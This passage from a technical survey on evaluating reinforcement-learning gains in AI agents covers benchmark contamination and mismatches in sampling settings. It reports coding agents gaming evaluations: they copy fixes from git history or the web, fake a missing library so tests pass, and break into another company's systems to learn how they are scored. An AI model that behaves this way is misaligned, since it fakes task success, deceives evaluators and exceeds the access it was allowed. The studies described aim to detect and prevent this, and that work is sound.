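Because of the random split, the test tasks share the shop, its policies and all 23 tools with the training tasks. This is a test of new tasks only, and learning where the shop keeps its information could account for much of the gain. The team also used outside benchmarks:

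| Benchmark | What the agent does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | Customer support in the same shop | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service in another shop | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| BFCL Simple | Single calls to software functions | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL Parallel | Several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks in 32 different applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

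τ²-Bench Retail is a fairly close relative of Corecraft, since both involve helping customers of a shop. A gain there shows that the agent learned more than one company's records, but not that it became better at unrelated work. Toolathlon is a stronger test. Its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, and the trained model completed 19 of them in all three runs, compared with 10 before training. The gain could still be uneven across types of work, because some categories have as few as four or five tasks.

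These gains of 2 to 7 points outside Corecraft are no larger than many in Xi and colleagues' table, but they are large relative to the 11 points gained in Corecraft itself. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the environment's realism, its varied tasks and its expert-written criteria. A much larger model, a short training run or a similar way of calling tools could also explain it. Liu, Guan and colleagues' results with Sokoban are a reason to doubt that realism is essential. Testing this would require training the same model on simpler versions of the shop, which Mehta and colleagues leave for future work.

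## Answers that leak from the environment during the test

A model can find the answer to a task during the test even if the task was never in its training data. A model answering a maths question has only the prompt and its weights, but a coding agent can open files, search a project's history and often use the web, and any of these may contain the answer.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, calls this "solution contamination". The term covers cases where an agent reaches information that the evaluator didn't mean it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. Unlike contamination through training data, solution contamination can affect tasks written after a model's release.

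In 2025, CAISI searched its own test logs for cases where agents had found leaked answers. In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the agent has to find a secret string. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 sometimes found the string in walkthroughs published online, and agents found another in a configuration file accidentally left in the environment. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix. Such cases were rare, and CAISI estimated that they produced at least 0.3% of the results on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

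### The fix in the repository's history

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task is a bug report or feature request that the project has since resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, but doesn't see the tests that grade its work. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

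Each task runs in a container, a package that holds the project and everything needed to run it. The projects use Git, which stores every change as a "commit". To build a container, developers copied a project and set it back to the commit before the fix. This restored the old files but didn't delete the later commits, so the fix remained in the project's history.

In 2025, users of the benchmark reported that agents were reading those later commits. The maintainers removed them from new containers, but other benchmarks had the same fault. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found it in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the clean-up had covered only Python projects. After *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed the later commits, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

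*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) made the same comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Opus 4.6 fell 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%, and GPT-5.4 fell 3.32 points. These drops don't closely match how often the agents opened the fix. Opus 4.6 opened it in 4.67% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 5.33%. An agent may open the fix for a bug it could have solved anyway, which would explain why GPT-5.4's drop was smaller than its rate. Chance or hints in other commits may explain why Opus 4.6's drop was larger than its rate. The leak's effect also depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to inspect the history, the leak raised the scores of two Qwen models by 17% and 21%.

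### Fixes that models remember

Cleaning the containers doesn't stop a model from using fixes it remembers from training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file needed changing. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time. This suggests memory but doesn't prove it, because bug reports often mention the faulty part of the program.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has more direct evidence. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for 15 turns each. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini recited both when given only the task's ID. These were conversations, not runs in a container, so leaked history can't explain the answers. GPT-5 had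 seen the fixes and could have given hints, but a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memorization had added to any score.

A model's memory is especially useful when a test is unfair. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

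Unfair tests were common among the tasks that models still failed. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no one could pass the faulty tasks by ordinary work, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Further progress would depend increasingly on knowing what the original fix looked like.

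In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

Answers soon leaked in SWE-Bench Pro too. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, used a model to review 731 attempts at the benchmark by Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. Of the attempts that succeeded, 63% had retrieved the fix.

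Jain then removed the history and blocked all websites except those that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.8 lost only 14 of its 87 points in the closed environment, although about 55 of the 87 had come from attempts that retrieved the fix. If it kept all its other successes, it could still solve about three quarters of the tasks it had copied. Some of those later solutions may have come from memory, which a closed environment can't prevent.

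The leak had a larger effect on comparisons between models. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Open environment | Closed environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |

The score rose by 14.8 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in the open environment, where answers leaked, but by only 6.0 in the closed one, so 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with the leaks and lower without them.

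On SWE-Bench Pro, closing both routes lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point in Jain's tests, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found a drop of almost 7 points from removing later commits alone. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The two studies used different set-ups, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For instance, agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Evaluators therefore can't simply subtract a correction measured in one set-up from a score obtained in another.

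In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Many of the tests required details that the instructions left out, which a copied fix would include but a correct solution written from scratch might not. Some of the points agents lost when the leaks were closed may therefore reflect bad tests rather than a lack of skill.

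### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, dealt with the leaks and the broken tasks together. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. When they changed an instruction, another engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a program from the new text. They kept the change only if that program passed the hidden tests.

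During this work, a leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. Once GitHub was blocked, it solved only 237 of these tasks, or 68%, which is close to the three quarters estimated from Jain's figures. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs would have produced more equal numbers.

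In the new version, the agent can connect only to the model that drives it, and the project's history no longer includes the fix. The grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh container instead of using the one the agent worked in. This matters because some agents that couldn't download a missing software library made a fake one, which passed in the original container and failed in the fresh one.

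Some of the results, in percent of tasks solved, were:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

Closing the leaks lowers scores, but the team also repaired unfair tasks, which raises them. Of 27 repaired instructions the team examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every system had failed before, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. The near-perfect scores therefore don't mean that the leaks are still open, though they leave the full benchmark little room to show improvement in the best models. The 51 hard tasks leave more room, but the team chose them partly because models had failed them, and a difference of a few points on so few tasks means little.

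The fixes were public before developers trained these models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol stops agents from looking up the fixes during the test but not from remembering them, so memory may still have contributed to the 99.4%.

### Tasks with no published answer

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) commissioned new tasks to try to prevent both problems. Engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to software they knew well, along with solutions that they didn't publish. They weren't allowed to use bugs that already had public fixes. The team released 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

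The team compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets to look for accidental overlap. They matched task IDs and commits, measured how similar the text and code were in meaning, and had a language model review the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks changed the same part of a program as a public task. The check can't cover private training data.

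The agents worked offline, with later commits hidden and the solution in a directory they couldn't read. Each of seven models attempted every task five times, and a solution could earn partial credit:

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 3.8% |
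| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but the 33-point gap doesn't measure contamination, because Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that current models found hard and graded them differently. The projects are public, so the models had probably seen much of the surrounding code in training, but the design largely rules out copying or recalling a published solution.

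### When the training environment leaks

If a test leaks answers, evaluators can correct the wrong score by closing the leak and running the test again, but a leak in a training environment changes the model itself because reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finding the answer.

Suppose GRPO runs eight rollouts on a bug that the model can't yet fix. Two rollouts find the fix in the history and pass, while the other six try to fix the bug themselves and fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two that copied get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes everything the agent did in the successful rollouts more likely, including the search for the answer. It also discourages the six attempts to fix the bug, even if some were close to working. On an easy bug, all eight rollouts may pass with or without copying, in which case the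 advantages are zero. Training would therefore reinforce copying mainly on hard tasks.

The habit can then inflate the measured gain. If the untrained model rarely looks for the fix and the trained model often does, a leaky test helps mostly the trained one. Using the same containers and decoding settings for both models doesn't remove this advantage, and neither does testing on new repositories if their containers have the same fault.

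*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes such a jump at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend of reinforcement learning, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20%, to about 64%. The team grew suspicious because other benchmarks showed no similar jump, and they traced the increase to later commits in the test containers. It isn't clear whether the training containers leaked answers too, so training may have rewarded copying directly, or it may have made the agent explore its environment more thoroughly.

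Removing the commits didn't end the problem, because agents then searched GitHub and other sites. Telling agents not to copy existing solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Adams and colleagues concluded that a reward based only on passing tests is not enough, and they are developing language-model judges to penalise copying. These judges can detect only the kinds of cheating the team already knows about.

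In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested what agents do when there is no leaked answer to find. Nine models attempted 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each, in a sealed environment. Agents looked for a leaked answer on 18 of the 20 tasks, and nearly every model did so at least once. Because no agent could use a leaked answer, the experiment doesn't measure any effect on scores.

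Gui attributes this to training in environments that leak. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks, as expected from the GRPO example, but the same would happen if agents searched more widely whenever they got stuck. A better test would compare models whose training differed only in whether the environments leaked. The results for Opus 4.8 also depended heavily on the set-up. Gui saw no clear attempt by that model, while Jain found that it had copied most of its successful answers when it had web access.

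Agents may look for information about the grader as well as the answers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents that broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### The cost of each safeguard

Evaluators can close the environment, keep tasks private or keep replacing them. Each method leaves a different gap:

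| Safeguard | Answers from memory | Answers found during the test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed environment | Still possible | Mostly blocked | Also blocks legitimate research |
| New, private tasks | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Expensive, and outsiders can't check them |
| Continually refreshed public tasks | Blocked until developers train on them | Still possible | Scores from different periods aren't comparable |

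Programmers normally use the web and a project's history, so a test that blocks them may understate what an agent can do in practice. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access even though some bug reports link to pages or images that explain the problem. It also bans two common commands for reading a project's history, and for some agents it counts a successful attempt as a failure if the agent used either command. This penalises an agent that used the history only to find when a bug first appeared. Removing just the later commits, as Dan and colleagues did, is a better compromise.

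Some tasks can't run offline. CAISI found that agents most often used the internet to install software packages. It decided to run its coding tests fully offline with the software already installed, but to allow package installation and access to selected websites in its hacking tests. Package sites can also leak answers, since o3 had used one to get a newer version of the code it was fixing. Jain's closed environment allowed access to such sites, so it may not have blocked every copied fix.

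A closed environment is less of a disadvantage when measuring a training gain, because the baseline and the trained model lose the same tools. It would still miss an improvement in legitimate web research. A developer who wants to measure that improvement needs an open test and has to check the logs for copied answers.

Publishing a sample of private tasks, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did, lets others inspect the method but not the remaining tasks. CAISI suggests also sharing the full logs for a representative subset.

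Private benchmarks also tend to be small because experts have to write them. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them. The 95% margins of error for the models' scores range from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, so a modest gain from training could easily go unnoticed, and running the same tasks more times would barely help.

Refreshed benchmarks, which use recently fixed bugs, are cheaper than commissioned tasks, but their tests can be as unfair as the old ones. Batches also differ in difficulty, so developers need to rerun the baseline on each one. Refreshed benchmarks still need a closed environment, because a bug usually becomes a task only after someone has published the fix, which an agent could otherwise find.

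## Making the sampling settings of training and testing agree

Training samples from the model to generate rollouts, and testing samples from it to generate answers. The training sampler should draw from the distribution the learner computes, because the updates assume that the rollouts came from it. Otherwise, training moves the weights in unintended directions.

The training sampler's settings can also differ from the test sampler's. This mismatch doesn't affect the weights, but it can change the measured gain. A team can train with a fully consistent system and still test at a temperature the model never trained with.

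### When the sampler and the learner disagree

One program usually generates the rollouts and another computes the updates. If the rollouts use top-k, top-p or a temperature of 0.7 while the learner computes ordinary temperature-1 probabilities, the two programs use different distributions. Wang, Steeves and Liu worked out how this mismatch affects the model.

Suppose every sampled token gets the same advantage c. This favours no token over any other, so on average it ought to change nothing. Let π be the learner's distribution and μ the sampler's. The average update is

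Σ_y μ(y) · c · ∇ log π(y) = −c · ∇ KL(μ‖π)

Here ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. KL(μ‖π) is the sum of μ(y) · log(μ(y)/π(y)) over all tokens y. It measures how far apart μ and π are, and is zero only when they are identical. The equation holds because μ stays fixed during the update, so the only part of the KL that depends on the weights is −Σ μ(y) · log π(y).

If μ and π are the same, the KL is at its minimum and the average update is zero. If they differ, a positive c moves the model towards the sampler and a negative c moves it away.

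In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, top-k sampling with k = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.625, 0.375 and 0. In the simplest model of an update, the average change in the logits is proportional to c · (μ − π), where π is the distribution before top-k and μ is the distribution after it. Here that is c times +0.125, +0.075 and −0.2. The token that top-k removed therefore becomes less likely if c is positive and more likely if c is negative, even though it is never sampled at this position.

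Wang, Steeves and Liu prove a general "sign law" for whether an update raises or lowers entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. A sampler is sharper than the model if it favours likely tokens more strongly, as top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 do. Under a sharper sampler, a positive constant advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. A flatter sampler, such as one with a temperature above 1, reverses these effects. A temperature above 1 followed by a cut-off is neither sharper nor flatter, so the direction depends on the model's probabilities. The law holds for small updates and doesn't predict the size of the effect.

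### Where a constant advantage comes from

The advantages in a GRPO group can have a constant part even though they add up to zero, because many training systems weight every token equally and wrong answers tend to be longer. Suppose a group has one right answer of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 and one wrong answer of 2,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.5. The average advantage over the 3,000 tokens is −0.17.

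How developers treat unfinished responses can change the sign of the token average. Some count a response that hits the length limit as a failure, which makes the average more negative. Others leave it out of the update but still count it as a zero in the group's average reward, so the remaining responses have positive advantages on average. In Wang, Steeves and Liu's runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, the token average was about −0.08 under the first rule and +0.30 under the second.

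With top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, entropy rose under the first rule and fell under the second, as the sign law predicts. With exact sampling (temperature 1 and no tokens cut off), it barely changed under either. At temperature 1.2, it fell under the first rule and rose under the second in all three seeds. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because a general effect of masking long responses would not depend on the sampler in this way.

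The effect can also reinforce itself. As unlikely tokens gain probability, the sampler cuts off more of the total probability, and the push away from the sampler gets stronger. When the team counted unfinished responses as failures and made no correction, held-out accuracy fell from about 46% to 28% by step 25 and to zero by step 50.

### Corrections and their effect on accuracy

The most direct correction is to have the learner use the sampler's distribution. If the sampler applies a cut-off, the learner removes the same tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 (renormalisation), which gives 0.625 and 0.375 in the three-token example. If the sampler uses a temperature T, the learner divides its logits by the same T. Developers can also avoid the problem by sampling from the model's unmodified distribution, with a temperature of 1 and no cut-off.

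Another common remedy is to multiply each token's update by an importance ratio, π/μ. This corrects for temperature but not for a cut-off. In the example, 0.5/0.625 and 0.3/0.375 are both 0.8, so the ratio makes the unwanted push 20% smaller without changing its direction. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, the sampler kept 99% of the probability on average, and 98% of the effect remained after this correction. The ratio can also hide the mismatch, because vLLM, a widely used program for generating rollouts, by default reports probabilities from before the cut-off, which makes the ratio 1.

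To measure the effect on a stronger model, Wang, Steeves and Liu took a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already trained for 20 steps with a truncated sampler and an uncorrected learner. They trained it for 10 more steps under different conditions, with four seeds for each, and tested it on 300 held-out problems and four public benchmarks:

| Training in the last 10 steps | Held-out problems | Public benchmarks, average |
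|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.7 | – |
| Truncated sampler, no correction | 75.3 | 56.4 |
| Truncated sampler, token average of advantages set to zero | 83.5 | 67.6 |
| Truncated sampler, renormalised learner | 84.2 | 66.4 |
| Exact sampling | 84.0 | 66.6 |

The renormalised learner led the uncorrected one by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.6 to 15.1). Some of this lead may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps, so it isn't an estimate of what the correction would add to a fresh run. Ten steps are also too few to show which corrections last. Setting the token average to zero worked about as well as renormalisation here, but in longer runs with the smaller model it only delayed the collapse. A renormalised learner avoided the collapse and reached 69% by step 100.

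Setting the token average to zero added 8.2 points with the truncated sampler but only 0.2 with exact sampling. A team comparing training methods with only the truncated sampler could easily credit the gain to a better algorithm, when the change mainly repairs a problem caused by truncation.

### How common the mismatch is

Wang, Steeves and Liu also surveyed 123 technical reports, papers and public training recipes. They left 18 out of their count because they had collected those specifically from software that cuts off tokens by default. The other 105 divide as follows:

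| Training sampler | Entries |
|---|---|
| Not disclosed | 50 |
| Nothing cut off, temperature matched in the learner | 46 |
| Cut-off, corrected in the learner | 2 |
| Cut-off, not corrected | 5 |
| Temperature not applied in the learner | 2 |

Of the 55 entries that disclose their sampler, 7 (13%) train with an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models are among the 50 entries that don't disclose it, so the figure describes public recipes and may not apply to the leading companies.

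Developers can introduce a mismatch unintentionally. One training framework, ROLL, samples by default at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and makes no correction. Another, Megatron-LM, leaves top-k unset in its training code. Judging by the code, the server then takes the value from the model's configuration file, which sets it to 20 for Qwen3.

### Numerical differences between programs

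Even with identical weights and settings, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities, because they add and round numbers in different orders. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces these differences token by token in a sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to a competition problem.

Numerical differences between the training and inference software are usually small. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured an average gap of 0.0008 in the log-probability of each sampled token with standard vLLM. A sampler that keeps 99% of the probability creates a gap of at least 0.01, more than ten times as large. The two figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough.

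The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two programs then occasionally give a token very different probabilities. The exact importance ratio for such a token can be enormous and make the updates very noisy. Developers therefore cap the ratio, skip the affected tokens, use higher numerical precision, or make both programs use the same sub-networks.

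Liu, Wang and colleagues reduced the mismatch in their coding agent by more than half, from about 0.0003 to 0.00012 on their measure, by keeping a few sensitive quantities in higher precision, without slowing training.

### One improvement, four different gains

Now suppose that training went well and only the test settings are in question. A model has two possible answers to every prompt, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55. Applying the temperature formula to both models gives these success rates:

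| Test setting | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5 |
| Temperature 1 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 20 |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100 |

Both models use the same setting in every row, so each comparison is fair in that sense, yet the gain ranges from 5 to 100 points. Under greedy decoding, the score depends only on whether the correct answer is the more likely one, and training happened to raise that answer's probability above one half on every prompt.

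Greedy decoding can also miss an improvement. If training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy rises by 30 points at temperature 1 but doesn't change under greedy decoding, because the wrong answer is still more likely. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 also adds 30 points at temperature 1 and none under greedy decoding, because the correct answer was already more likely.

Real benchmarks mix all these cases, so the differences partly cancel out. Temperature also acts on each token instead of on whole answers, which makes its effect harder to predict. But the example shows why the measured gain can depend on the settings even when both models use the same ones.

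The gain is even less certain if the trained and untrained models use different settings. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and the trained model scored 23.1% on AIME 2024 when sampled at temperature 0.6. The untrained model scored 10.0% at the same temperature and 16.7% with greedy decoding. The gain is therefore 13 points over the sampled baseline and 6 over the greedy one.

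The greedy score is imprecise because it comes from a single run on 30 problems. The sampled baseline is also uncertain, since it was 12.5% in the paper's main experiment. Still, someone who wants a single answer from the untrained model can use greedy decoding, so the smaller gain is relevant to them.

### Gains that change sign

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, September 2026) shows that the test temperature can determine whether training seems to have helped at all. The paper studies a method in which only a frozen copy of the model is given the reference solution. The model being trained writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. The method doesn't reward correct answers, so it isn't RLVR, but it raises the same question of how to measure the gain.

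The team tested four models on 120 competition problems with eight attempts at each. The lower temperature was 0.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.6 for the others. The last column, calculated from the published scores, compares each model's better score before training with its better score afterwards:

| Model | Change at lower temperature | Change at temperature 1.0 | Best score after minus best score before |
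|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.35 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.46 | −0.42 | +0.83 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +1.35 | −3.86 | −1.05 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −9.59 | −9.27 | −9.27 |

The sign of the difference between the trained and untrained models changes in three of the four cases. For Qwen3-1.7B, this is largely because the untrained model improved from 33.96% to 38.12% at the higher temperature, while the trained one improved only from 35.31% to 36.67%.

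Most of these changes could be chance. When Li and colleagues retested the untrained Qwen3-1.7B at temperature 0.6 with two other seeds, it scored 35.10% and 35.31%, and the second score equals the trained model's. The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.7 points, so the difference between two gains, which involves four scores, has a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. Qwen3-1.7B's change of 2.8 points is about twice that. OLMo's change of 5.2 points is harder to explain by chance.

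The large loss for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is about the same at both temperatures. A nine-point change that holds at both temperatures can support a claim that training changed the model's performance, so testing at a second temperature is most informative for small gains. If a gain of a point or two disappears when the temperature changes, it is too fragile to support a claim that training improved the model.

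### Match, fix or tune

Developers have three reasonable ways to choose the test settings, and each answers a different question.

Some evaluators use the training sampler to test the model both before and after reinforcement learning. The best argument for this is that reinforcement learning raises the success rate under that sampler, so using it on held-out prompts tests directly whether the improvement carries over when only the prompts change. It also makes test scores comparable with the training reward. The drawback is that developers often choose a high temperature to get varied rollouts, and the model may make many careless mistakes at that temperature before reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature might then produce part of the gain without any training.

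Others use one fixed setting for every model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with at most 8,192 tokens. They used validation problems to choose which saved version of the trained model to keep, but not to set the decoding parameters. A fixed setting is easy to reproduce, suits comparisons among many models, and prevents researchers from giving their own model a favourable temperature. However, the same setting doesn't always suit every model equally well, as the untrained Qwen3-1.7B shows.

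The third option is to tune the settings separately for each model on validation prompts, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend after finding that temperature changed scores by up to 15 points. This compares each model at its best, so it doesn't attribute to training an improvement that a better temperature would have provided. It works only if the search is equally thorough for both models and the validation set is large enough. With 30 validation problems, the search would mostly select settings that scored well by chance. Tuning on the test problems would inflate both scores, which is also a weakness of the last column above.

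In the two-answer example, the gain from training is 10 points when both models are tested at the training temperature of 1, and 20 points when both are tested at 0.5. If developers can choose a different temperature from 0 to 1 for each model, the gain can reach 55 points, because the untrained model does best at 1 and the trained model does best at 0 (greedy decoding).

| Policy | Question it answers |
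|---|---|
| Match the training sampler | Did the success rate that training optimised rise on new prompts? |
| Fix one setting | How do the models compare under common conditions? |
| Tune each model | How much does training add if users choose good settings for both? |

To measure performance in deployment, a company should test its model with the settings it will offer customers, such as temperature 0.7 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, whatever sampler it trained with. To learn whether customers will notice an improvement, it should compare the new model with the current product, each with the settings customers get, even if those settings differ. As with the game-playing agents, the best amount of randomness depends on how many attempts count.

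Li and colleagues combined two of these policies. They gave each model its own settings, such as temperature 0.6 for the Qwen3 models with thinking on and 1.0 for Qwen3.5-4B, and used the same settings before and after training. This isolates the effect of training on each model but is less suitable for deciding which model benefited most.

A paper about what reinforcement learning achieved is usually most informative if it tests the models before and after training with the same fixed sampling settings, then repeats the test with the settings used in training. Readers need to see both gains unless they are similar, in which case the choice of settings hardly matters. A claim that training is worth the compute also needs a baseline with tuned sampling settings, because changing the temperature takes much less compute than training.

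### A partly matched coding agent

Arctic-SWE, the coding agent that Liu, Wang and colleagues trained to fix software bugs, generated its training rollouts at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, so the sampling distribution matched the learner's apart from numerical differences. The standard test also used temperature 1 but added a top-p cut-off of 0.95, so its settings only partly matched those used in training.

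A cut-off at 0.95 can affect an agent noticeably because the agent writes so many tokens. If the sampler removes 1% of the probability on average, as in Wang, Steeves and Liu's runs, a 1,000-token response sampled from the full vocabulary contains about ten tokens that the test sampler would have blocked. Some of these are harmless synonyms, but others could break a command.

The difference probably helps both the trained and the untrained agent. It may help the untrained agent more, because training tends to make tokens that lead to failure less likely. The measured gain would then be smaller than under the training sampler. Only a test without the cut-off could confirm this guess.

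Wang, Steeves and Liu's maths results suggest that such a difference need not be a serious problem. They used the truncated sampler in all tests of the 9-billion-parameter model. The models trained with exact sampling did as well as those trained with the truncated sampler and a renormalised learner, so training without a cut-off and testing with one did not measurably hurt performance.

The harness, the program that gives an agent its tools and passes the results back to the model, can matter more than the sampler. When trained on one unmodified data set, Arctic-SWE scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified. FrogNano, an agent trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model, scored 61.5% according to its developers, but 56.4% in a harness similar to Arctic-SWE's. The change of harness increased Arctic-SWE's lead from 0.5 to 5.6 points. Neither comparison is neutral, since each agent may do best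 in the harness it was trained in.

### Templates, length and turns

The prompt format can also differ between training and testing. The chat template had a large effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's disputed baseline. In newer models, the template often also turns thinking mode on or off. Before training, three Qwen3 models in Li and colleagues' study averaged 53.5% with thinking on and 15.8% with it off.

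Gains caused by a difference in thinking mode can be mistaken for learning. In one experiment, the model wrote its training answers with thinking off, while a copy of the model that had seen the solution scored them with thinking on. Tested with thinking on, the trained models gained 2.7 points on average. They still gained 1.9 points when the copy had not seen the solution, so most of the gain seems to have come from the difference in mode. Li and colleagues used the same mode throughout their later experiments.

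Smaller differences are easy to overlook. Li and colleagues' training prompts began with the label "Problem:", but their test prompts did not. The difference is unlikely to matter much, but developers can easily rule out any effect by using the same text in both.

When testing imposes a tight length limit, training can raise a model's score without making it better at solving problems. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right when it has room to finish, and the answers that get cut off would have been right just as often. Before training, 70% of its answers fit within the limit, so it scores 42%. Training shortens its answers, so 90% now fit and the score rises to 54%. With a generous limit, both versions score 60%. The 12-point gain comes from finishing more answers, which is useful if the product has the same tight limit.

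The opposite can happen when training makes answers longer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' model averaged 6,504 tokens per answer after training, up from 3,248, so a limit of 4,000 would have hidden much of its improvement. Li and colleagues trained mostly on the first 1,024 tokens of each answer but allowed up to 38,912 in the test for the smaller Qwen3 models. Most of what these models wrote in the test came after the first 1,024 tokens. Developers often train with short limits to save computing time, so a difference between the training and test limits can be reasonable, but readers need to know about it.

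Arctic-SWE trains and tests agents with the same limits of 100 turns, 32,768 tokens per response and 131,072 tokens in total. Four responses of the maximum length would use up the total, so an agent that writes a lot per turn can run out of tokens long before it runs out of turns. Raising only the turn limit would help an agent that takes many short steps but do little for one that writes long responses. During training, an attempt that hits one of these limits earns no reward, so the limits also affect which habits the agent learns.

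### What a paper should report

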